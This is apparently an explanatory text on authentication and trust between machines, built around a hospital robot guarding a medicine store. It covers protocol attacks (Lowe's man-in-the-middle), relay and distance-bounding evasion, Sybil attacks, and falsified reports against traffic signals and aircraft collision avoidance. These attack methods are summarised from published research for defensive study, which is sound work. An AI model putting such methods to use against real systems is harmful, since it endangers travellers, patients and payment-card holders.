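The synthetic can't read the message it intercepts at step 3, so it forwards it to Dana's badge, which can. The badge is waiting for a reply from the delivery machine that contains Na and a new number, and the forwarded message fits. At step 5 the badge decrypts Nb and sends it to the synthetic. The badge has correctly identified the machine it is talking to, but the robot now accepts the synthetic as Dana. The synthetic also knows both nonces and can use them to authenticate further messages. If the robot were a bank, Lowe notes, the synthetic could ask it to move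 £1,000 out of Dana's account.

To repair the protocol, the robot adds its own name to message 2, which becomes {B, Na, Nb}Ka. When the synthetic forwards the message at step 4, Dana's badge checks for the delivery machine's name, finds the robot's and stops. The synthetic can't replace the name because it can't read the message and doesn't know Nb.

Needham and Schroeder ended their paper by warning that such protocols are prone to "extremely subtle errors that are unlikely to be detected in normal operation". Seventeen years passed before Lowe found the attack on theirs. Burrows and colleagues had examined the protocol closely in 1989 and found a different weakness, that the parties can't tell whether the public keys from the server are current. But their logic did not try to deal with untrustworthy participants, and their analysis assumed that Nb was a secret between the robot and Dana,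 whereas in Lowe's attack Dana's badge sends Nb to the synthetic.

A computer search can find errors that people overlook. In *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR*, Lowe described Dana, the robot and the most general intruder as three interacting processes. FDR, a program that compares such processes with a specification, searched for any sequence of events in which the robot accepted a conversation with Dana that Dana had not started. It found the six steps above. It found no attack on the repaired protocol, but it had searched only a small system in which each honest party could take part in a single run. Lowe therefore proved by hand that an attack on a system of any size would imply an attack on the small one.

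Paulson (1997), in *Mechanized proofs of security protocols*, studied both versions with a proof checker in about 30 hours of work. These results assumed that nobody could break the encryption without the key. Backes, Pfitzmann and Waidner (2008), in *Justifying a Dolev-Yao Model under Active Attacks*, later proved the repaired protocol secure with actual cryptographic algorithms. The hospital can therefore be confident in the repaired protocol as long as nobody steals a key and the software follows the design, but the proofs do not cover where Dana is.

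### When the right badge answers from the wrong place

In a relay attack, the synthetic could stand at the medicine store with a device that imitates a badge, while an accomplice stands beside Dana in the canteen with a device that imitates the door's reader. The robot issues a challenge, the two devices forward it to Dana's badge and return the badge's signed answer, and the robot opens the door. The synthetic doesn't have to know what the messages mean. Lowe's repair doesn't help here, because every name is correct and the badge has answered a challenge that came from the robot.

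Avoine, Bingöl and colleagues, in *Security of Distance-Bounding*, trace the relay attack to a chess puzzle that Conway described in 1976. A player takes on two grandmasters by post and copies each one's moves to the other, and so is certain to win one game or draw both. The paper also describes an experiment in which Hancke relayed a contactless card's answers to a reader over a radio link with a range of about 50 metres.

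Criminals now do this with payment cards. *Analysis of NGate malware campaign (NFC relay)* (Ratajczak, 2025) describes attacks on customers of Polish banks in which a malicious app on the victim's phone relayed signals from the victim's card to a device at a cash machine. *New NGate hides in NFC payment app, possibly built with AI* (ESET, 2026) documents a similar campaign in Brazil, with an app that could also capture PINs.

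A button on the badge would stop the accomplice from using the badge while it was in Dana's pocket. But people can press a button for the wrong reason. Avoine and colleagues describe a relay attack that Drimer and Murdoch built against British chip-and-PIN cards. The customer sees a small price on a doctored terminal and enters a PIN, while the card pays for something expensive in another shop.

The robot could instead measure how far away the badge is. *Association-based Privacy Attacks in Wireless Protocols* (2026) credits Brands and Chaum with introducing this method, distance bounding, in the 1990s. It relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. The robot sends a challenge, times the reply and calculates

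d = c × (t_m − t_d) / 2

where d is the distance, c is the speed of light, t_m is the measured time and t_d is the time that the badge takes to respond. The result is halved because the signal travels there and back.

Light covers about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, a billionth of a second. Suppose the robot accepts badges within 3 metres, and a badge takes exactly 10 nanoseconds to respond. A signal needs 20 nanoseconds to travel 3 metres and back, so the robot accepts replies that arrive within 30 nanoseconds. Dana's badge is in the canteen, 150 metres away. The round trip takes 1,000 nanoseconds, so even if the relay devices add no delay, the reply arrives after 1,010 nanoseconds. The robot calculates a distance of 150 metres and keeps the door shut.

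However, the badge can't produce a digital signature in 10 nanoseconds. Avoine and colleagues consider a card that takes 100 milliseconds to compute a response, with a variation of 0.1 per cent. That tenth of a millisecond is enough to make the measured distance wrong by 15 kilometres. Practical designs therefore time only the exchange of single bits, and do the slow cryptography before or after it.

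In a well-known design by Hancke and Kuhn, the badge and the robot share a secret key. They exchange nonces and use them with the key to compute two lists of bits that nobody else can predict. The robot then sends random bits one at a time, and the badge answers each 0 with the next bit from the first list and each 1 with the next bit from the second. A synthetic at the door can't wait for Dana's badge to answer, but it can send the badge guessed challenges in advance. On average, half of its guesses will match the robot's challenges, and in those rounds it will have the correct answer. In the other rounds, it can answer at random and be right half the time. Its chance of passing each round is therefore 3/4, and its chance of passing 32 rounds is (3/4)³², or about 1 in 10,000. Adding rounds lowers this chance further.

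Distance bounding shows that something near the door can give the badge's answers, but it may not be Dana or her badge. If Dana is helping the synthetic, she can send it both lists of bits just before the timed exchange. The synthetic can then answer instantly while she stays at home, and because the lists work only once, she hasn't given it lasting access. Researchers have designed protocols to discourage this, usually by ensuring that anyone who shares enough to pass once also reveals the long-term key, but Dana could still lend the synthetic her badge.

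An attacker can also make the measurement wrong by changing the shape of the radio pulse, which the receiver uses to work out when the pulse arrived. *Security Analysis of Time-of-Arrival Estimation via Cross-Correlation under Narrow-Band Conditions* (Anliker, Coppola and colleagues, 2026) simulates a filter that makes each pulse appear to peak early. The filter shortened distances measured with one of Bluetooth's newer ranging methods by up to 18 metres. That would be enough to make a badge in the next room seem close, but not one in the canteen. Much shorter pulses limit how much an attacker can shorten the distance this way, so the hospital should choose the radio as carefully as the protocol.

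### What software is the visitor running?

Some machines, such as an honest delivery machine, are legitimate visitors. The robot can use a certificate to check which machine holds a key, but not whether somebody has replaced that machine's software. Remote attestation addresses this by having a device the robot already trusts sign a statement about which software the machine is running.

Taos contained an early form of it. Each machine has a private key that only its start-up firmware can use. When the machine starts, the firmware signs a certificate for a newly generated key, which in effect states that the new key speaks for this machine running this operating system. The operating system gets the new key but not the original. In Wobber and colleagues' example, a file server can conclude that a request came from a machine called Vax4, running a known operating system, on behalf of a user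 called Bob. If somebody had started Vax4 with different software, the certificate would have named that software instead, and the server could have refused the request.

The hospital could require the delivery machine to attest in the same way and to answer a fresh challenge with the new key. This would stop a synthetic from falsely claiming to run the approved delivery software, unless it had extracted the firmware's key or could relay the challenge to a machine that does run the software. It would also help with the sincerity rules in older agent languages, by confirming that the visitor is running the code an inspector checked.

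But an approved program can still send a false message. If a porter scans the wrong box, the delivery machine will report the wrong drug, and the attestation will still be valid. The same is true when a sensor fails. An attestation made at start-up describes only the software that the machine loaded then, so if an attacker later takes control through a bug, the old certificate still names the approved system. Attestation gives the robot a reason to rely on the machine only if somebody has already examined the software and found it reliable for this purpose.

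### "I am human"

Attestation can help a machine show what it is, but a synthetic posing as a person will not provide an attestation, and a person has no firmware to produce one. A signature can't prove that the sender is a person either, because a program can use a private key as easily as a person can. People reach the robot only through channels, and a synthetic with access to the same channel can send the same signals.

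Somebody therefore has to check the person by other means and sign a statement of the result. Recent proposals for personhood credentials take this approach, mainly for use online. An issuer, such as a government office, confirms that an applicant is a real person who doesn't already hold one of its credentials. The person can then prove to a website that they hold a credential without giving their name. With suitable cryptography, a person keeps the same pseudonym on one site but has a different one on every other site. Each site can therefore limit a person to one account, but two sites can't use the pseudonyms to link their records of the same person. Somebody who wants 10,000 fake accounts would need 10,000 credentials, whereas today they may only need a program that fills in 10,000 forms.

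The website trusts the issuer's statement that the key belongs to a human, and issuers make mistakes. Needham and Schroeder wanted a careless authentication server to affect only its own clients. A careless issuer of personhood credentials would do wider damage, because every website that accepted its credentials would admit the synthetics that had fooled it. Websites could accept only the strictest issuers, but strict checks would exclude people who lack documents or who refuse to have their faces or eyes scanned. A few dominant issuers could also shut someone out of much of the internet by refusing or revoking a credential. Having many issuers would reduce each one's power, but one person could then collect a credential from each.

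A more basic objection is that people can sell or lend their credentials, lose them to thieves or let an AI agent use them. A credential shows that an issuer once dealt with a human, but not that a human is sending this message. Distance bounding can't help a website whose honest users are thousands of kilometres away. The privacy protections make the problem worse, because sites that can't link pseudonyms will struggle to notice when one credential is in use on hundreds of sites at once. An issuer could make lending harder by requiring a face scan at every use, but the website would then be relying on a report from a camera it can't inspect, on a device that belongs to the person it is trying to check.

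## Theory: when a claim itself can be checked

The robot can check some claims without knowing who is speaking. If a visitor says that 8051 = 83 × 97, the robot can multiply the two numbers, and the answer is the same even if the visitor is a synthetic with a stolen badge. Few claims made at a door can be checked this way. Usually the robot has to consider what the speaker stands to gain, or ask other witnesses, and theorists have worked out the limits of each method quite precisely.

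### Claims that carry their own proof

The visitor did the hard part by supplying the factors. The robot could find them alone by dividing 8051 by each prime number in turn, succeeding at the 23rd, which is 83, but it needs only one multiplication to check them. The difference in work grows quickly with the size of the numbers. A computer can multiply two 300-digit primes in well under a second, but nobody has published a practical way to recover them from the product.

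Sometimes even the check seems to take a lot of computation. Suppose a hospital group has a table A showing how many patients on each ward receive each treatment, and a table B showing how much of each drug each treatment uses. A contractor's computer sends a third table, C, with the claim that it is the matrix product AB, which gives the amount of each drug that each ward needs. With 1,000 wards, 1,000 treatments and 1,000 drugs, repeating the calculation in the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications.

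A random test named after the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds takes about three million multiplications. The hospital's computer picks a column r of 1,000 random 0s and 1s. It multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares this with C times r. The two columns always match if C is correct, and they differ at least half the time if C is wrong anywhere.

To see why, let D = AB − C, and suppose D has a non-zero entry d in row i and column j. Row i of D times r is then d × r_j plus a sum that depends on the other entries of r. If those other entries are fixed, changing r_j from 0 to 1 changes the total by d, so the total can't be zero both times, and at least one of the two values exposes the error. A wrong table therefore passes one trial with a probability of at most 1/2. It passes 20 independent trials with a probability of at most 1/2²⁰, about one in a million, and the 20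 trials take only 60 million multiplications in total.

The hospital must choose r after it receives C. A contractor who knew r in advance could fill the table with errors that cancel out in the test, just as a synthetic that knew the robot's next nonce could prepare an answer to it.

In an interactive proof, the checker goes further and asks the speaker a series of random questions. Suppose the robot's camera records only black and white. A visitor shows it two vials and claims that one has a red cap and the other a green one, but on camera the caps look identical. The robot takes the vials behind a screen, swaps them or not at random, brings them out again and asks the visitor whether it swapped them. A visitor who can see a difference always answers correctly. If there is no difference, the visitor can only guess, and 20 correct guesses in a row are again a one-in-a-million event. (Strictly,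 the robot has learned that the visitor can tell the vials apart, perhaps by a scratch on one of them.)

In an interactive proof, a weak checker tests a claim by questioning a powerful speaker that it does not trust. By 1990, complexity theorists had proved that such a checker can confirm any result a computer could reach with a moderate amount of memory, even if the calculation would take far too long to repeat. A small chance of error remains, but the checker can reduce it to any desired level by asking more questions.

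The claim must still be one that a calculation or a test at the door can settle. Freivalds' test can confirm that the contractor multiplied correctly, but not that ward four has nine patients on morphine. Arithmetic also can't establish that Dana works at the hospital.

### Claims from a speaker with something to gain

Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender gives up nothing to send it and the receiver can't check it. As cheap talk, "I am staff" is worthless at the medicine store, because the nurse and the synthetic both want the door to open and would both say those words if saying them opened it.

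Cheap talk can carry some information when the speaker and the listener want nearly the same thing. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled a sender who knows a fact and a receiver whose response to the sender's message affects them both. For example, suppose a ward needs between 0 and 60 litres of saline tonight, with every amount equally likely, and only the ward's ordering program has the true figure. The robot aims to deliver exactly what the ward needs, while the program aims to get 3 litres more as a reserve. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the amount delivered and its own target. If the 60-litre range is scaled to 1, the program's bias, b, is 3/60, or 1/20.

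Only messages vaguer than an exact figure are stable under these conditions. If the robot accepted every figure, the program would do best to add 3 litres. A robot designed with this in mind would subtract 3, so the program would do best to add 6, and so on.

| Ward's true need | Message | Robot delivers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 8 litres | "a little" | 4 litres |
| 8 to 28 litres | "some" | 18 litres |
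| 28 to 60 litres | "a lot" | 44 litres |

When a ward needs exactly 8 litres, its program aims for 11. The robot delivers 4 litres if the message is "a little" and 18 if it is "some". Both miss the target by 7, so the program gains nothing by choosing one message over the other. "A little" gives it a better result if the need is slightly lower, and "some" does if the need is slightly higher, so it has no reason to send a false message. The robot has no reason to deliver a different amount either, because each delivery is the midpoint of the range that the message describes.

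The ranges get longer, from 8 to 20 to 32 litres. At a boundary x, the sender's target, x + b, must lie halfway between the two deliveries. If the ranges on either side have lengths L₁ and L₂, their midpoints are x − L₁/2 and x + L₂/2, and the point halfway between these is x + (L₂ − L₁)/4. So L₂ − L₁ = 4b, and each range must be longer than the previous one by 4b, here 12 litres. With N ranges, the extra lengths add up to 2bN(N − 1). Something has to be left over for the first range, which gives the condition used in the tutorial *Cheap talk and strategic communication*:

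2bN(N − 1) < 1

The largest N that satisfies this is the smallest integer that is at least

−1/2 + 1/2 · √(1 + 2/b)

For b = 1/20, the square root is √41, or about 6.40, and the expression comes to 2.70, so there can be at most three distinguishable messages. For b = 1/4, the square root is 3 and the expression comes to exactly 1, so a program that aims for 15 litres too many can convey no information. The robot delivers 30 litres whatever the message, and the ward does worse on average than if its program could commit to reporting the truth.

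The formula gives a maximum, since the robot can always ignore every message, in which case the program can send anything. In *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the original proof that these partitions exist and supplied a correct proof.

Older agent languages required programs to be sincere. In this model, the sender is roughly honest out of self-interest, but only because the receiver knows what the sender wants. The robot would have to know that the ward wants 3 extra litres rather than 15, and wards are unlikely to volunteer this.

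The hospital can get more information by making false claims expensive. Suppose it takes a deposit from every visitor and keeps it if the claim turns out to be false. Unlike a penalty after the fact, a deposit doesn't require the hospital to find the visitor again. If a liar gains G from getting in, and the hospital later detects a fraction p of false claims, lying doesn't pay when

p × deposit > G

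A costly signal, such as a deposit, separates honest speakers from liars only if it costs liars more. If a synthetic can sell the stolen morphine for £5,000 and the hospital detects half of all false claims, the deposit has to exceed £10,000 to deter theft. A nurse whom the hospital wrongly accuses once in 1,000 visits would lose only about £10 a visit on average. But she would need to have £10,000 available at two in the morning, and a well-funded thief might be more able to provide it than she would.

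Sometimes the speaker can't lie about a fact but can keep quiet about it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces the study of this situation, called verifiable disclosure, to papers by Grossman and Milgrom in 1981. Suppose delivery machines bring vaccines with a tamper-proof log of how many hours each crate has spent outside a fridge. A machine can withhold the log but can't alter it, and it earns more for fresher vaccines. Machines whose crates have spent zero hours outside will show their logs. The robot can then infer that any crate without a log has been out for at least an hour. That gives machines with one-hour crates a reason to show their logs, then those with two-hour crates, and so on until only the worst crates arrive without logs, so the robot can judge a crate by its missing log even though the machine has claimed nothing.

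This reasoning depends on the robot knowing that every machine has a log to show. If some loggers break, an honest machine may have no log, and the robot can't tell it apart from a machine that is withholding one.

### Claims checked against other witnesses

When a robot can't check a claim itself, it can ask other robots what they have observed or heard. The trouble is that a liar can tell different witnesses different things. Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, described this with generals who surround a city and must agree by messenger whether to attack, although some of them are traitors. (Lamport is not the Lampson who worked on the logic of "says".)

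In another scenario, robots A, B and C guard three entrances to the hospital. A has seen a suspicious visitor and sends B and C an order, either "lock" or "open". All honest robots that receive the order must do the same thing, and if A is honest, they must do what A ordered. One of the three may be a liar, and the other two don't know which.

Suppose first that A is honest and sends "lock" to both B and C. B and C then tell each other what they heard, but C lies and says that A sent "open". B must lock, because A is honest.

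Now suppose A is the liar. It sends "lock" to B and "open" to C, and C truthfully tells B that A said "open". B has received the same messages as before, so it must lock again. C is in the same position with the orders swapped, since it has "open" from A and a report from B that A said "lock". By the same reasoning, C must do what A told it and open. The two honest robots have done opposite things, so no rule can meet both requirements.

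Lamport and colleagues advise readers to be very suspicious of informal arguments like this, which have also "proved" false results, and cite a rigorous proof in their earlier paper. They then extend the result to larger groups. If a method let six robots cope with two liars, three robots could use it by each simulating two of the six. One liar among the three would control only two simulated robots, so the method would let three robots cope with one liar, which is impossible. In general, coping with m liars takes at least 3m + 1 participants. Settling for approximate agreement, such as locking within ten minutes of one another, doesn't reduce the number.

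Four robots are enough to reach agreement when one of them lies. Robot A sends an order to B, C and D. Each of them passes on what it received to the other two, then follows the majority of its three reports. If A orders "lock" and D lies by reporting "open", B still has "lock" from both A and C. If A lies, then B, C and D are all honest, so they end up with the same three reports and make the same decision, whatever it is. This method takes nine messages for four robots with one liar, 156 for seven robots with two, and 3,609 for ten robots with three.

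Digital signatures remove the need for the fourth robot. If A signs every order, C can no longer invent an "open" that A never sent. If A signs "lock" for B and "open" for C, B and C can exchange the signed orders, see that A has contradicted itself and fall back on a default, such as locking. Lamport and colleagues proved that with unforgeable signatures the honest participants can agree however many liars there are. In practice, the robots still need a time limit and roughly synchronised clocks to tell when a message is missing. They must also number their orders so that nobody can pass off an old signed order as new.

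Even without signatures, the method assumes that a receiver knows who sent each message and that nobody can tamper with messages between honest robots. Witnesses therefore can't replace authentication entirely.

The result also concerns agreement, not truth. If A's camera is broken and A honestly reports an intruder who isn't there, the robots will all agree to lock the doors anyway. Lamport and colleagues make the same point about a faulty input device in a computer, and recommend using several separate devices, such as extra radars in a missile defence system. With several sensors, the robots can share all the readings and take the median. If more than half of the readings are accurate, the median lies within the range of the accurate ones. Signing the readings doesn't remove the need for an accurate majority, because most of the witnesses could sign the same false reading.

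### One liar posing as many witnesses

A machine that counts witnesses assumes that each one is separate. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) distinguishes between an entity, such as a physical robot, and an identity, the name or key it presents to others. In a Sybil attack, one entity presents many identities. Signatures do not prevent this, since a synthetic can generate a thousand key pairs and sign with all of them.

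Suppose seven honest robots share reports without signatures. They can tolerate up to three false identities, because tolerating three liars requires at least ten participants. A fourth false identity breaks the guarantee, and with eight the synthetic outvotes all seven honest robots combined.

Douceur asked how a computer could tell identities apart without a trusted authority to vouch for them. The computer could give each identity a task that one entity can't do for two identities at once. For example, it sends a random value y and asks for values x and z such that the hash of x, y and z together ends in a certain number of zeros. Finding a solution takes many attempts, but the computer can check it with a single calculation. Like a deposit, the solution is a costly signal, but it requires computing time instead of money.

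The puzzle has to be easy enough for the weakest honest robot to solve in the time allowed, so if the synthetic has 100 times that robot's computing power, it can solve 100 puzzles and present 100 identities. The computer must also test everyone at the same time. Otherwise, the synthetic can solve puzzles for one identity after another, without limit.

Asking accepted members to vouch for newcomers does not help much. If a newcomer needs three members to vouch for it, a synthetic that has obtained three identities can use them to vouch for as many more as it likes. If honest robots test newcomers at different times, even an attacker with the resources for only one identity can obtain several. With 30 honest robots, for example, it can pass the tests of three under one name, then those of another three under a second name, and so on, until it has ten identities that three honest robots each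 vouch for.

Douceur concluded that without a central authority, Sybil attacks are always possible except under unrealistic conditions. The authority may be hard to notice. Some systems identify computers by their internet addresses, so they rely on the bodies that allocate addresses. Others rely on whoever puts keys into the hardware. Douceur warned designers to watch for such dependence, because an apparently unrelated change to how addresses work could remove the protection.

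A robot's physical location offers another way to check its identity. Gil, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Guaranteeing spoof-resilient multi-robot networks*, used it to detect false identities without distributing keys. A radio signal reaches a receiver both directly and by reflection from walls and furniture. Gil and colleagues put two antennas on a small drone, which spun on the spot to measure how strongly each signal arrived from each direction. Identities that come from one transmitter share nearly the same pattern, even if they report different positions. The drone's software gave each identity a confidence score between 0 and 1 and treated those below 0.5 as false.

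The researchers tested the drone in a room with walls and obstacles, using up to ten ground robots, one of which could pose as several extra robots. They compared their method with an existing one that uses only signal strength.

| Attacker | False identities detected | Honest robots wrongly flagged | Detected from strength alone | Wrongly flagged from strength alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 96.3% | 3.0% | 81.5% | 9.1% |
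| Moving | 96.3% | 6.1% | 85.2% | 6.1% |
| Varying its transmission power | 100% | 3.0% | 74.1% | 27.3% |

Gil and colleagues also tested a drone making deliveries to two real robots while an attacker reported six false locations. Across ten layouts, a drone that accepted every report flew an average of 41.78 metres. With the directional method it flew 12.05 metres, close to the 10.91 metres it would have flown had it known which reports were false. In another task, two drones had to position themselves near the robots they served. Over 12 runs, false identities drew unprotected drones an average of 3.77 metres from the best positions, compared with about 2 centimetres for protected ones.

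Reflections helped the system distinguish honest robots from false identities. In a chamber that absorbed reflections, the system mistook an honest robot for a false identity when the robot stood directly in line with the attacker, and it needed an angle of about 3 degrees between the two to tell them apart. In an ordinary room, it could tell them apart even when they were in line.

The tests assumed that each attacker had a single antenna. If a synthetic left ten cheap transmitters around the building, they would produce ten different patterns, and the drone would correctly conclude that the signals came from ten places. Gil and colleagues' method makes false witnesses more expensive because each needs its own hardware. *Lightweight Sybil-Resilient Multi-Robot Networks by Multipath Manipulation* (2019) proposes a version for smaller robots, with one antenna and a set of tags that reflect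 signals in turn.

*On the Impacts of Redundancy, Diversity, and Trust* (2020) raises a different objection, that radio noise makes any guarantee of this kind probabilistic. It proposes instead to count all identities with the same digital signature as one. This works with certainty against an attacker that copies an existing robot many times. It doesn't help if the attacker can register new keys, so somebody still has to control registration.

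### Making false reports expensive in a robot swarm

Once the number of robots is fixed, the remaining problem is that some may send false reports. This is convenient to study in robot swarms, which are groups of simple robots that coordinate without a leader. In *Blockchain Technology Secures Robot Swarms*, Strobel, Castelló Ferrer and Dorigo (2020) showed that faulty or malicious robots can prevent a swarm from reaching agreement with the usual methods. They proposed using a blockchain, a record that every robot keeps a copy of and no single robot can rewrite.

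Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo (2023), in *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy*, tested the idea with up to 24 real robots. The robots wandered over a floor of black and white tiles and had to agree on what percentage was white, which was 25 per cent. Up to nine of the 24 falsely reported 0 per cent every time, as a robot stuck on a black tile might.

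Each report cost a robot 40 tokens. All robots received a small income, which the system paid less and less often. A program on the blockchain collected as many reports as there were robots, rejected any that were too far from the swarm's current estimate, and averaged the rest. Robots with accepted reports got their 40 tokens back and split the tokens that rejected robots had paid. If the program rejected three of 16 reports, for example, the other 13 robots each gained about 9 tokens. A persistent liar would run out of tokens and have to stop. Connected cars can also check whether one another's reported positions are plausible.

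Without liars, the median error was 0.6 percentage points, about the same as with a plain average. With nine liars, it stayed below 2.2 points. A plain average of 15 accurate reports and nine zeros would be about 15.6 per cent, an error of more than 9 points. The real robots ran each setting only five times, but 20 simulated runs of each gave similar results. In simulations with up to 120 robots, a quarter of them liars, the median error stayed below 3 points.

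Strobel and colleagues describe the cut-off as a difference of 0.2 from the current estimate, which would normally mean 20 percentage points. But if nine zeros pulled the first average down to 15.6 per cent, those zeros would be within 20 points of it and the program should have accepted them. The reported errors imply that the program used a stricter cut-off. The results are still evidence that the swarm excluded these liars, but a designer couldn't safely copy the rule from its description.

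The liars were also easy to spot, because they kept giving the same extreme answer. Strobel and colleagues got similar results in simulation with liars that gave random answers, but they acknowledge that a cleverer robot could listen to the others and report a value just inside the cut-off. It would keep earning tokens while slowly biasing the estimate. They suggest that each robot first send a hash of its report, then reveal the report only after every robot has sent its hash. This would stop a liar from adjusting its answer to the current round's reports, but the liar could still base its answer on the previous round's estimate.

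The program rewards agreement with the swarm because it has no independent way to examine the floor. In one run, two honest robots sent inaccurate reports early on, when they had seen only a few tiles, and earned much less than the other honest robots for the rest of the run. This hardly matters when the goal is an average over a whole floor, but the same rule would penalize a robot for reporting a gas leak that the others hadn't passed.

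The method also depends on closed membership and an honest majority. The experimenters fixed the list of robots at the start, which makes them the trusted authority that Douceur's argument requires. The problem is harder in an open swarm, where different owners can add robots and members may have competing interests without being faulty. *A blockchain-based information market to incentivise cooperation in swarms of self-interested robots* (Van Calck, Pacheco and colleagues, 2023) proposes that such robots buy and sell information so that cooperating is profitable.

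*Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO* (2026) describes a swarm that governs its own membership through rules on a blockchain. In one of its simulations, a new liar joined a swarm of eight robots every 120 seconds, and the 2023 method still reached the correct estimate when the liars were simple. However, malicious members can abuse self-government by targeting honest robots. The simulations prevented Sybil attacks by adding a robot only when another left. In a real open swarm, somebody or something would have to enforce that limit and detect when one robot tried to join under several names.

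A liar can also interfere with what the witnesses see rather than with the vote. *Swarm Oracle* (2025) describes tests in which real robots had to agree on which coloured landmarks were valuable. Some attackers sent false reports, some refused to vote, and some did both, depending on the landmark. Others drove in front of the honest robots' cameras and switched on blue lights.

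## Tests of rule-based control systems fed false reports

Some traffic signals and most airliners follow rules that depend on reports from other machines. A signal can lengthen a green light because a car reports that it is approaching. A collision-avoidance system can tell pilots to climb because another aircraft's radio reports the same altitude. Engineers designed these rules assuming the reports would be true, and researchers have since tested what happens when some are false.

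### One false car at a traffic signal

The US Department of Transportation sponsored the Intelligent Traffic Signal System, or I-SIG, which controls traffic signals at junctions where cars broadcast their positions and speeds by radio. It reduced total delay by 26.6 per cent at real junctions in Arizona and California.

I-SIG uses each car's position and speed to estimate when it will reach the stop line. It enters the estimates in a table with a row for each second, up to 130 seconds ahead, and a column for each of eight traffic movements, such as a left turn from the north. A planning algorithm then searches for the order and length of green lights that would minimize the cars' total delay. It skips any movement for which no car is waiting or approaching. The controller carries out the first stage of the plan, takes a new snapshot of the traffic and plans again.

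In *Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2018) tested whether one car could disrupt I-SIG, a system that plans traffic signals using reports from cars. The car gave its true identity and signed its messages correctly, but lied about its position and speed. They tried every false report the car could make in each of 873 snapshots of simulated traffic. In 99.9 per cent of the snapshots, at least one false report increased the total delay, even though more than 100 cars typically contribute to a plan. The most harmful report increased the delay by 68.1 per cent on average. If an ordinary signal caused 100 minutes of delay, I-SIG would reduce this to 73.4 minutes, and one lying car would raise it to 123.4.

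The cause was a shortcut that Chen and colleagues call the "last vehicle advantage". The roadside computer has only five to seven seconds to produce a plan, so the developers limited it to two stages. Each movement gets only one green light, and the algorithm tries to fit every expected car into it. A car that claims it will arrive very late therefore keeps one light green while real cars wait at the others. When cars reported truthfully, two-stage plans caused only 6.5 per cent more delay than five-stage plans, so the developers had little reason to avoid them based on ordinary tests. With five stages, the algorithm can leave a late car for a second green light, and the most harmful false report increased delay by only 11.5 per cent.

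I-SIG has another weakness while some cars still lack radios, a period that could last 25 to 30 years. To estimate how many cars without radios are waiting in a lane, it finds the farthest stopped car that has one, treats the queue as reaching back to that car, and allows 6.56 metres per car. If one car falsely reports that it has stopped 100 metres back in an empty lane, I-SIG calculates a queue of about 15 cars.

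Chen and colleagues also ran hour-long simulations of a real junction, using traffic counts from their own video. The false car now sent a report every time the signal made a plan.

| Cars with radios | Stages planned | False report | Added delay, single snapshots | Added delay, one hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | Late arrival | 68.1% | 66.7% |
| 100% | 5 | Arrival time or movement | 11.5% | 4.8% |
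| 75% | 5 | Phantom queue | 33.5% | 181.6% |
| 50% | 5 | Phantom queue | 34.6% | 193.3% |
| 25% | 5 | Phantom queue | 34.3% | 133.2% |

Phantom queues did far more damage over an hour because a five-stage plan can make some cars wait for a later green light, and the next false report can make the same cars wait again. Queues for left turns eventually spilled out of their lanes and blocked traffic going straight. On one approach, about 22 per cent of the cars that arrived during the jam took more than seven minutes to make a half-minute trip.

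The faster roadside computers that Chen and colleagues propose would therefore fix the last-vehicle weakness but not the phantom queues. The researchers also propose algorithms that still work well when few cars have radios, and checks against sensors that the road authority controls, such as the detectors already buried at many stop lines. I-SIG checked that a reported position was within the junction's boundaries, but its only information about a car sending false reports came from that car.

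The attacker in these tests knew how the algorithm worked. *Impact Evaluation of Falsified Data Attacks* (Huang, Wong and colleagues, 2020) considered an attacker who did not know this and had to build a substitute model of the control logic. *On Cybersecurity of Traffic Signal Control System With Connected Vehicles* (Feng, 2022) used a similar attacker on a test platform with simulated traffic and real radio units. One false car per signal cycle increased average delay by 23.0 per cent when every car had a radio. When half the cars had radios, a false arrival time increased delay by 17.6 per cent and a phantom queue by 8.7 per cent. The 23.0 per cent figure falls between the results of Chen and colleagues for two-stage and five-stage plans, but the phantom queue increased delay far less than in their hour-long simulations. The comparison is rough because Feng's false car also had to imitate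 normal driving, and the junction and traffic were different.

Feng considers it unrealistic to try such attacks at real junctions, so the evidence comes from simulations of drivers at one junction at a time. These simulations can't show how many people would take another road, or how soon an engineer would notice the jam and return the signal to a fixed timetable.

### An aircraft that isn't there

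Airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) as a last defence if pilots or air traffic controllers make a mistake. It sends radio queries to nearby aircraft, whose transponders reply automatically. Longo, Strohmeier and colleagues (2024) explain in *On a Collision Course* that TCAS obtains the two most important facts, altitude and range, in different ways. It relies on the altitude the other aircraft reports in its reply, but calculates the range from the time between query and reply, after subtracting a fixed delay that every transponder is supposed to observe.

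Distance bounding uses the same calculation but requires a secret key for a correct reply. TCAS uses no secret key and assumes that the other transponder kept to the standard delay, so the calculated range also depends partly on an unverified claim.

TCAS uses repeated measurements of range to estimate how many seconds remain before its aircraft and another are closest. In the highest band of altitudes, it issues a traffic advisory, a warning to look for the other aircraft, at about 48 seconds. At about 35 seconds it issues a resolution advisory, an order to climb, descend or change the rate of climb or descent, if the aircraft would otherwise pass within 700 feet vertically. Two airliners approaching each other at a combined 900 knots would get the warning about 12 nautical miles apart and the order at about 9. Both times are shorter at lower altitudes. If both aircraft have TCAS, the systems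 coordinate so that they don't both order a climb.

Pilots have to obey orders from TCAS, a collision-avoidance system, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. The rule followed a collision over Überlingen in Germany in 2002, when TCAS told one crew to descend and the other to climb. The first crew obeyed, but the second followed a controller's instruction to descend. Requiring pilots to respond within seconds prevents accidents like this one but leaves them little time to question a false alert. Some aircraft now carry out the orders automatically.

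Earlier attempts to deceive TCAS had failed, largely because of the range measurement. Longo and colleagues succeeded in a laboratory, using certified aircraft equipment with its antennas in a shielded box. The cockpit display showed an aircraft that did not exist, and TCAS issued a traffic advisory and then an order to climb. In 200 trials with a stationary false aircraft, the advisories took up to 10 seconds to appear and the orders up to 20.

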